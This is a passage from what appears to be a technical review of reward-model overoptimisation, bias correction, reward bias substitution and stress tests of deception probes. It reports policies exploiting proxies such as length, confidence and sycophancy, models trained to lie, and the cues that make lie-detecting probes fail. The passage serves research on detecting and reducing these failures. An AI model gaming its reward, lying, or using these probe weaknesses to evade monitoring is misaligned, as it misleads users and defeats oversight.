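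Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the result as an effective number of independent models, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$. For five models with a correlation of $r = 0.5$, it is 1.67. They estimated it at about 1.5 for a panel of four real evaluators, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Panels of language-model judges have the same problem.

Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more because it favours answers whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the errors have light enough tails, the highest of $K$ scores overstates that answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the error variance of the ensemble's average score. This bound excludes any constant error shared by every answer to the prompt. If each model's error is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and there are 64 candidates, the bound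 is $2.9s$ for a single model, $2.2s$ for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and $1.3s$ for five independent models. The correlated ensemble has the same bound with 64 answers as a single model has with 12.

Disagreement between members is a poor warning sign because, as their errors become more correlated, the members agree more while their average becomes less accurate. With $n = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, the expected variance between the members' scores is $0.4s^2$, and the other $0.6s^2$ is error in the average that disagreement doesn't reveal. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the variance between scores falls to $0.08s^2$ and the error variance of the average rises to $0.92s^2$.

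Analysing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose all five models give long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same whether long answers are really two points better or all the models overrate them. Telling which is true requires an outside measure of quality, such as human labels or a program that checks answers.

Afrin and Shihab had such a program in one experiment, which used grade-school maths problems and a policy that solved only 3% of them. They compared six ways of using five evaluators to select from 32 answers. With the plain mean, the selected answer was correct for 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The other methods ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Ensembles of five beat single evaluators by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

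### When adding members would be enough

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a condition under which ensembles would solve the problem. The condition is that the reward models are independent draws from a training process, and the average score over all possible draws equals the true reward. A policy optimised against the mean of $n$ such models then approaches the quality of one optimised against the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This matches the formula above with $r = 0$, where the typical error is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

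If the average over all possible draws is biased, the policy still converges, but it ends up optimised for the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the shared failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The theorem and the correlation formula describe shared errors differently. If the preference data favour long answers, every reward model trained on them will tend to favour long answers too. This shared error is a bias if we treat the data as fixed, and the models' remaining errors can then be independent. It is a correlation if we consider how errors would vary across datasets. Adding more models trained on the same data does not remove it in either case.

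The theorem is also little help in deciding how many members a developer needs. Its worst-case constant is $e^{2m/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $m$ is the largest score in absolute value. With $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is nearly 5 billion. The real gap may be far smaller, but the paper includes no ensemble experiments to measure it.

### Training the members to differ

Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have tried to increase the diversity of ensemble members that share a pretrained model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a small trainable update to them. The update is a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. $A$ projects the hidden features onto a few directions,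 and $B$ maps the result back to the layer's output space. Each ensemble member has its own $A$ and $B$.

Zhai and colleagues found that such ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too similar. They therefore stack the members' $A$ matrices on top of each other and reward a high value of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm of the stacked matrix, which is the sum of its singular values and is high when the rows point in many different directions. The denominator is the matrix's overall size, so larger weights alone can't raise the ratio. If two members both read only the direction $(1,0)$, the ratio is 1. If one reads only $(1,0)$ and the other only $(0,1)$, it is 1.41, the highest possible value for two rows.

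On human preferences between assistant replies, a single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reward model reached 68.5% accuracy. An ensemble of five LoRA models reached 71.0%, and adding the diversity term raised this to 72.0%. On Reddit summaries with a much smaller model, accuracy was 69.7% with or without the diversity term.

The effect on uncertainty was clearer. As the policy moved away from its starting point, disagreement rose gradually in the diverse ensemble but jumped early in the ordinary LoRA ensemble, which made it hard to tell good answers from overoptimised ones. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimised unless the researchers also subtracted a penalty for disagreement. They compared the final policies with ones trained on a single reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the diversity term.

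This method has the same weakness as orthogonal input gradients, since two members can rely on orthogonal directions that both encode length. Zhai and colleagues also train the members jointly on their average score. Jeffares and colleagues found that models trained this way can differ by making errors that cancel out.

The members of ensembles that use less compute have even more in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear output layers on one shared network. In reinforcement learning, this did about as well as three separate reward models, although the three outputs draw on the same features. The separate models may not have learned very different features either. But *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear output layers did.

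### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the reward models' weights instead of their scores. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model with different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings, and sometimes start from different checkpoints. Averaging the weights produces a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member.

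Their theory treats a reward model as a set of features, each of which a training run learns with some probability $p$. When the scores of many models are averaged, a feature has weight $p$. When the models' parameters are averaged into a single model, the feature has weight $p^2$, because the layer that extracts it and the layer that uses it are both averages. Suppose 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another. Averaging scores gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.2, while averaging parameters gives them weights of 0.81 and 0.04.

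WARM therefore does the opposite of a diversity penalty, since it keeps features that the runs share and suppresses those that only a few of them learn. This is useful when the rare features are accidents, such as memorised labelling errors. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of scores did, and was slightly more accurate on summaries from new policies.

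Weight averaging is less useful when the feature the runs share is the proxy. If every run learns to favour length and only 30% learn to check a summary against the post, averaging weights keeps the contribution of length at 1 and reduces that of checking from 0.3 to 0.09. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a reliance on length that all the members share, and suggest combining it with other methods, such as invariance penalties. A developer who already knows about the length bias could also penalize it directly.

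On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with WARM, which averaged the weights of six reward models, beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not improve the best result. WARM also beat an ensemble that averaged the models' scores, although that ensemble had only two members to save computing resources.

The same large language model supplied the preference labels and judged these wins, so any bias it had towards longer summaries would have counted as quality, as with Coste and colleagues' gold model.

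WARM also only works if its members start from the same pretrained model, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks generally produces a model that performs badly. It therefore can't use differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) continues this line of work with a reward model that has several expert subnetworks and later merges them.

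### Different scores or different features?

None of these studies shows that the members of an ensemble rely on different features. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often reward models agreed on scores and rankings, Zhai and colleagues encouraged differences in weights and measured differences in scores, and Afrin and Shihab analysed correlations between errors. *WARM* discusses features only in its theory. Two reward models can rely on the same cue and still give different scores if they weight it differently, like the five models that added between 0.8 and 1.2 points for length.

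The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' results on lists. Of the five policies each trained on one member of the ensemble, three came to use lists in roughly half of their answers, as did the policy trained on the whole ensemble. The other two used lists less often, so their reward models may have relied less on list formatting. If so, the ensemble had some useful variety, but its mean score still encouraged lists, as most of its members did. The difference could also have come from chance in training the policies.

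A more direct test would edit the answers, as *UNMASK* does for classifiers. A researcher could turn an answer into a list, pad it or remove its numbers, while keeping the rest of its meaning fixed, and record how much each member's score changes. If all five scores rise when the answer becomes a list, the members all rely on that cue, even if their scores otherwise differ.

None of these studies tried training reward models to disagree on the policy's own answers, then asking people to label the answers on which the models disagree most. The policy's answers are unlabelled data from the new distribution and are very easy to collect. Developers could use a penalty like the one in DivDis or ACE, but it would have to act on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, since reward models could otherwise disagree just by adding different constants. They would also have to reapply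 the penalty as the policy changed.

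## Removing known biases from reward models and what replaces them

A developer who knows that reward models overrate length can remove the effect of length from the score instead of hoping that other cues will outweigh it. This is useful for proxies that every member of an ensemble rewards, since averaging their scores can't remove those. But most such methods correct only for cues that someone has noticed, and a policy that can no longer gain from one proxy may learn to exploit another.

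### Penalizing a named cue

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token, which assumes that the bias grows in a straight line with length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalize any statistical relationship between a cue and the reward model's hidden features, including curved ones. They turn the cue into a yes-or-no label $b$ for each pair of answers, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Training then alternates between two steps:

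1. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the hidden features of the two answers.
2. The reward model trains on the preferences, with a penalty for how well the classifier predicts $b$.

For pair $i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

$$\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)$$

Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $\log 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.9 + \log 0.1)$, or 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. With an accurate classifier, the average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between the features and the cue, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. The reward model computes its preference from these features, so the preference can't contain more information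 about the cue than the features do.

The penalty reduced natural length bias only slightly. Li and colleagues trained on 80,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answers were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). An ordinary reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, with a correlation of 0.533 between length and score. The penalty reduced the correlation to 0.468, so length accounted for 22% of the variation in scores instead of 28%.

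The penalty worked much better on biases that the researchers had planted. They added pairs of answers that differed only in bold text or list formatting, and labelled the formatted version as better. These pairs made up about 2% of the training data, but an ordinary reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the planted pairs worked just as well on formatting but gave lower accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark.

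Training Llama 3.1 8B with Li and colleagues' length-corrected reward model also raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2, compared with 63.3 when it was trained with an ordinary reward model. However, about three quarters of the 3.4-point gain came from one benchmark, the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

### Several cues at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize a whole list of cues together. They compute each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and have GPT-4o rate other attributes, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

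$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2\sum_j \text{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two scores, $\Phi_j$ is the $j$-th cue, and $K$ measures how similar the two answers are across all cues, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the cues match, $K$ is close to 1 and the loss favors a slightly wider gap. This makes sense because the cues can't explain why people preferred one of two such answers. But $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so at a gap of 1 a matched pair produces a gradient only about 7.5% larger than a pair with $K = 0$. The other term more directly penalizes correlations between scores and cues across each training batch.

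The resulting reward model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary Llama 3 8B reward model and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench it had the highest average of 13 models, 71.0% against 70.1% for the runner-up, although the models were trained on different data. It scored 46.9% on the benchmark's hardest questions, where five other models did better. The rewards it assigned were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy.

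Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method works better when the shortcuts are known in advance. The choice of attributes can also do harm. Helpfulness is one of the attributes GPT-4o rates, and if the penalty treats it like the others, it discourages the reward model from rewarding something people want.

Removing several biases at once may also make the removal of each less effective. Li and colleagues trained reward models on data where the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly in preferred answers, then tested them with the phrase on rejected answers. An ordinary reward model was 82.6% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one penalized for sycophancy alone and 84.4% for one penalized for both sycophancy and length. The joint penalty also reduced the correlation with length less than the length penalty alone did. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was still highest with both penalties.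 The comparison omits the sycophancy test result for the model penalized only for length, so it doesn't show whether removing length bias strengthened sycophancy.

### Separating features without naming a cue

CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not need a list. It splits the language model's hidden features $h$ into two smaller vectors, a "causal" one, $z^c$, and a "non-causal" one, $z^n$, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Leaving aside two terms that limit how much information each vector holds, the split minimizes

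$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\lVert h - \hat h(z^c,z^n)\rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(z^n)$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second requires that $h$ can be reconstructed from the two vectors together. The third uses an adversary that predicts people's preferences from $z^n$, and training reverses the adversary's gradient to make $z^n$ useless for that prediction.

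It is unclear why this should remove a proxy, because nothing in the objective distinguishes a cue that causes people's preferences from one that only predicts them. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length predicts their preferences, so training against the adversary removes length from $z^n$. The reconstruction term still requires length to be encoded somewhere, so it ends up in $z^c$, the vector that determines the reward.

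CausalRM still did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in a set of dialogues. A reward model that followed only this prefix, and guessed when it didn't separate the answers, would get 80% of the training pairs right. They put the prefix on 30% of test answers regardless of quality. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate on test pairs from the same source than one trained on clean data, and 5.8 points less accurate on other datasets. For CausalRM, the drops were 1.7 and 1.1 points. The limit on information in $z^c$ doesn't obviously explain these smaller drops, because a single prefix takes very little information to represent.

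A policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of math problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. Training with InfoRM, which is also meant to filter out irrelevant features, lowered the policy's score from 66.9% to 48.0%.

Yang and colleagues also grouped preferred mathematical answers by length and found that CausalRM's average score hardly varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The other reward models gave longer solutions much lower scores. The usual length penalty would have made that bias worse, so a developer who knows which cue a reward model relies on still needs to check whether the model favors or penalizes it.

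### Reward bias substitution

All these tests mainly measure whether the reward model still relies on the cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examine what the policy does once the cue no longer raises the reward. They define reward bias substitution as a failure in which correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto other, correlated proxies.

Their analysis treats a correction as an operation on the score. On some fixed test set, fit the reward model's scores $\tilde r$ as a weighted sum of measurable cues, $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, and call the weights $g_1, g_2, \ldots$. To remove cue $i$, subtract its share:

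$$M_i(\tilde r) = \tilde r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

By construction, repeating the fit on the same test set after the correction gives a weight of exactly zero on cue $i$ and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction always passes this check.

Removing one cue from the reward can also change how much the policy uses another. Suppose the score is the answer's length plus half its confidence, with both cues measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's answers. If the cues follow a normal distribution and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, optimisation moves each cue's average by its own weight plus the other cue's weight times their correlation. If longer answers tend to hedge, so that the correlation is −0.5, average confidence moves by $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$. After the developer removes length from the score, it moves by 0.5. The reward model's weight on confidence is still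 0.5, but the reward for length no longer holds confidence down.

The result depends on the starting policy:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in confidence before removing length | Shift after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies optimised before and after it. They look at whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other proxy changes:

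| True quality | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on which test set the developer used to estimate the weights, such as one labeled by humans or one labeled by a language model.

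The definition counts any change in another proxy, even an improvement. In the last row of the example, removing the length bias halves the shift in confidence, but the correction could at best count as a "contaminated success".

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

In the example, the reward model, the correction and the test set can be identical in all three rows, so no score on that test set could distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction leads to successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, yet any score on the fixed test set is the same for all four, even if it uses the true quality of the test answers. The result applies to ranking accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the main evidence that Ye and colleagues give for their method.

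The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that benchmark scores are generally uninformative. It also assumes that the test answers and the starting policy's answers come from different distributions, which is normal for reward model benchmarks.

Rankings also don't capture the scale of a reward model's scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Removing a cue usually changes the spread of the scores, so a corrected reward model can have a stronger or weaker effect on the policy even if its accuracy stays the same.

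By a companion theorem, the outcomes become distinguishable once the evaluation includes answers from the policies optimised before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those answers define the outcomes. Telling the outcomes apart in practice still requires a measure of true quality and a list of proxies to track. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-$n$ selection or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

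### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To show substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. They penalized length by subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each setting. The table compares the policies trained with no penalty to those trained with the 8-point penalty.

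| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

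Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. This is plausible because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to score their absence as confidence. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from forcing the policy to write less, which would be closer to overcorrection. Penalizing length and confidence together could help separate the two explanations.

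The damage also varies with the setup. Li and colleagues used a plain length penalty of 0.1 points per 100 tokens as a baseline, with a larger policy and a different training algorithm. The policy trained with this penalty scored 7 points lower on MMLU and only about 2 points lower on TriviaQA than one trained on an ordinary reward model, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table.

Sycophancy did not clearly change in Lamparth and colleagues' training runs, but they found a link between sycophancy and length in a separate set of 14,375 answers. Eight language models wrote these answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a reward for brevity could favour sycophantic answers. When the researchers asked the models for a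 yes-or-no verdict instead, the verdicts had no reliable link with length.

Image recognition has an earlier version of this problem. In 2023, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues) reported that images often contain several shortcuts and that suppressing one can make a classifier rely more on another. For example, an animal classifier that can't use the background might rely more on an object that usually appears next to the animal. The classifier changes in that case, whereas in reward bias substitution the reward model's reliance on the other proxies can stay the same while the policy exploits them more, so inspecting the reward model may not reveal the problem.

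### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-$n$ selection. One, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

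Best-of-$n$ selection, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for shorter or longer answers. On grade-school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the four strongest had a larger bias than before the correction. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case.

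The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), removes a direction in the reward model's features that represents the cue. This method still improved true quality for four of the five reward models, so correcting a single bias does not always backfire.

The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations matters for the newer methods too. Ye and colleagues penalize correlations across a batch of different prompts, and the near-zero correlations they report on RM-Bench are also pooled across prompts. A reward model could have a near-zero pooled correlation with length while favouring long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

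Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Another twelve showed that the policy improved but did not report enough about other proxies to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers, even though a length penalty seems likely to affect it.

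### When length carries real information

Length is sometimes more than a proxy for quality, because a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked, and a longer proof may include a step that a shorter one skips. Suppose 100 extra tokens improve an answer by 0.3 points on average, but the reward model adds 1 point for them. Removing the length effect entirely would replace an overestimate of 0.7 with an underestimate of 0.3. Removing 70% of it would be right, but the preference data don't show that 70% is the correct share.

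This makes the correlations in these papers hard to interpret. The 0.468 correlation that remained in Li and colleagues' reward model could be mostly bias, or could partly reflect longer answers that really were better, so zero is not clearly the right target.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. In the first, the cue carries no information about quality but the developer subtracted too much, so subtracting less fixes the problem. In the second, the cue is informative, and removing it destroys some information that rescaling generally can't restore. They suggest applying the correction at several strengths and measuring how true quality changes, which again requires optimising a policy at each strength.

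Their definitions treat mixed cues conservatively. If quality depends on length even after accounting for the other cues, length does not count as a proxy, and a policy that starts to exploit it does not count as substitution. Their method can therefore miss cases where, for example, correcting for sycophancy leads to padded answers.

### Would spreading reliance avoid substitution?

The theorem about removing a cue does not directly apply to a penalty that spreads reliance over many cues, because such a penalty doesn't remove any particular one. None of these papers trained a policy against a reward model with such a penalty and then tracked several proxies, so the arguments on both sides are inferences.

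The argument for relying on many cues is that the policy then gains little by exploiting any one of them. Suppose four cues always agree in the preference data. A reward model that gives one cue a weight of 1 fits the data as well as one that gives each cue a weight of 0.25. Now suppose the cues vary independently in the starting policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the KL penalty again has a strength of 1. The gain in score from exploiting a cue is its squared weight times its variance. With the first reward model, the policy moves one cue by a full standard deviation and gains 1 point. With the second, it moves each cue by a quarter of a standard deviation and gains $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$ points in total. If one of the four cues is accuracy, part of that gain is a real improvement.

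The argument against relying on several cues is that some are much easier to fake than others. Suppose the policy's answers already vary in confidence with a standard deviation of 4 on the same scale. With a weight of only 0.25, confidence offers a gain of $0.25^2 \times 4^2 = 1$ point, as much as the single cue did. If accuracy is hard to change and has a standard deviation of 0.5, it offers less than 0.02 points at the same weight. The policy would become more confident but hardly more accurate, even though the reward model weights both cues equally.

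Under this model, spreading reliance across cues helps when they are about equally hard to fake, but helps little when one is very easy to fake. Confidence, flattery and formatting seem easier for a language model to change than accuracy. A penalty for relying on too few cues could even do harm by making the reward model use an easily faked cue it had previously ignored.

The closest experimental evidence is that list formatting spread under Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. But those ensembles weren't trained with a penalty to make their members use different features, so the result doesn't show that such a penalty would fail.

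## Stress tests of deception probes and panels of monitors

Deception probes would be an easy place to try the penalties because they are small classifiers on a fixed language model. Tests from 2026 show that many of these probes rely on the wrong cues. Researchers have mostly tried to fix this by adding information, and hardly anyone has tried a penalty.

### How researchers train a deception probe

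A common recipe uses the same true statements under two different instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it in three steps:

1. Put a fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into the model's reply. Do this once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
2. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, and average them to get a vector $h$.
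3. Fit a logistic regression, $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, that predicts which instruction the model received.

Dropping the last five tokens often hides whether the statement turns out to be true, so the probe has to use how the instructions change the activations. An early probe of this kind had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. But the two instructions also ask the model to play different characters, and a probe can use that difference too.

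A developer needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) sets this threshold with 1,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The false positive rate therefore holds for ordinary requests, but it may be very different for fiction or sarcasm.

### When the truth is always the expected answer

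Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that produces complete correlation by design. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the correct move in the game are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could learn to detect either one.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. A truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 when evaluated as a detector of the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

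The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breaking the correlation. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the result shows that a truth probe can score far below chance even though the model's activations contain the truth.

Complete correlation doesn't determine which rule a probe learns, either. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival conversations. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations, which is another example of underspecification.

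### Honest text that sounds deceptive

A stress test needs examples in which a surface cue doesn't match the intended concept. In *Position*, a June 2026 critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on honest text that sounds deceptive. One probe was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The researchers labelled every reply as honest, so every alarm counted as a false positive.

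| Test | False positive rate, instruction probe | False positive rate, role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a scripted lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant describing the world | 4% | 96% |
| Alien describing the Earth, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

In the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse. Paraphrasing and translation also repeat someone else's lie but set off far fewer alarms, so the lie's content can't fully explain why the recital sets off so many. The difference may arise because the probes average their scores over the reply. In the published examples, the recital contains only the lie, while the paraphrases and translations come with ordinary remarks from the assistant, which could lower the average.

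Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes react to role-play framing, false statements or the topic of deception, but their tests can't distinguish between these explanations. The tests also don't include any real deception, which might score higher than the false alarms. In that case, a higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms.

### Fifteen personas that reject the facts

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models each answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the usual helpful assistant and once as a persona that rejects the relevant fact, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 replies, all true from the assistant and all false from the personas.

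In this dataset, a probe could get every label right just by detecting the persona's prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which both the true and the false reply follow the persona's prompt. They also built three smaller tests that reverse a particular cue:

- For likelihood, the model first sees many rounds in which wrong answers earn points, so that a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
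- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but doesn't tell the model to say it.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong answer follows the instruction.

The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first row is an earlier probe that the researchers adapted to chat.

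| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
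| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 on the compliance test means the probe ranked a correct answer in the wrong brackets as more honest than a wrong answer in the right brackets only about 3% of the time. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on this test. The eighth scored 0.956 but ranked the original persona replies mostly backwards.

The new probe was trained on true and false statements, and on questions where the prompt tells the model always to give the wrong answer. A correct answer to such a question is labeled honest even though it disobeys the prompt, so compliance no longer predicts the label. This training makes it unsurprising that the probe passes the compliance test. Better evidence is that it scored at least 0.900 on both persona datasets for all three models, which none of the earlier probes did.

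The three cues explain only part of the failures. The probe in the fifth row did worst on compliance but did well under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three cue tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt, so some other cue must have caused the low score.

The two research groups also disagree about what a probe should flag. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant character's false beliefs as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's as lies, because they contradict what the default assistant would say and could mislead users just as much. Both groups tested the same role-play probe design on the same language model. Flagging a character's false statements is an error in the first study and a success in the second, so a probe can't do well on both.

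### Matching probes to types of deception

If deception takes many forms, a developer could train a separate probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

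The larger figure relies on hindsight, because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the test data. Luck doesn't fully explain the figure, because the best probe on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But a developer would need labelled examples of the deception in question to pick the best probe.

A fairer test is to run each probe on the type it was designed for. On artificial datasets for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 and ranked among the top three for 8. Many of the 16 probes gave similar scores, so they amount to far fewer than 16 different detectors.

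The largest gain was on a dataset where the prompt pressures a model to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and the best matched probe scored 0.697. In one example, the prompt asks the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive. The probe seems to have relied on the compliance cue, since the truthful answer goes against the instructions.

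Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They take this as a sign that probes detect the intent to deceive. The result seems to be weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because changing the instructions also changes the role the model plays and what counts as obeying.

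Probes trained on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Matching with hindsight therefore closed only about a third of the gap, although probes trained on the test datasets could also exploit their quirks.

### More data and more expressive probes

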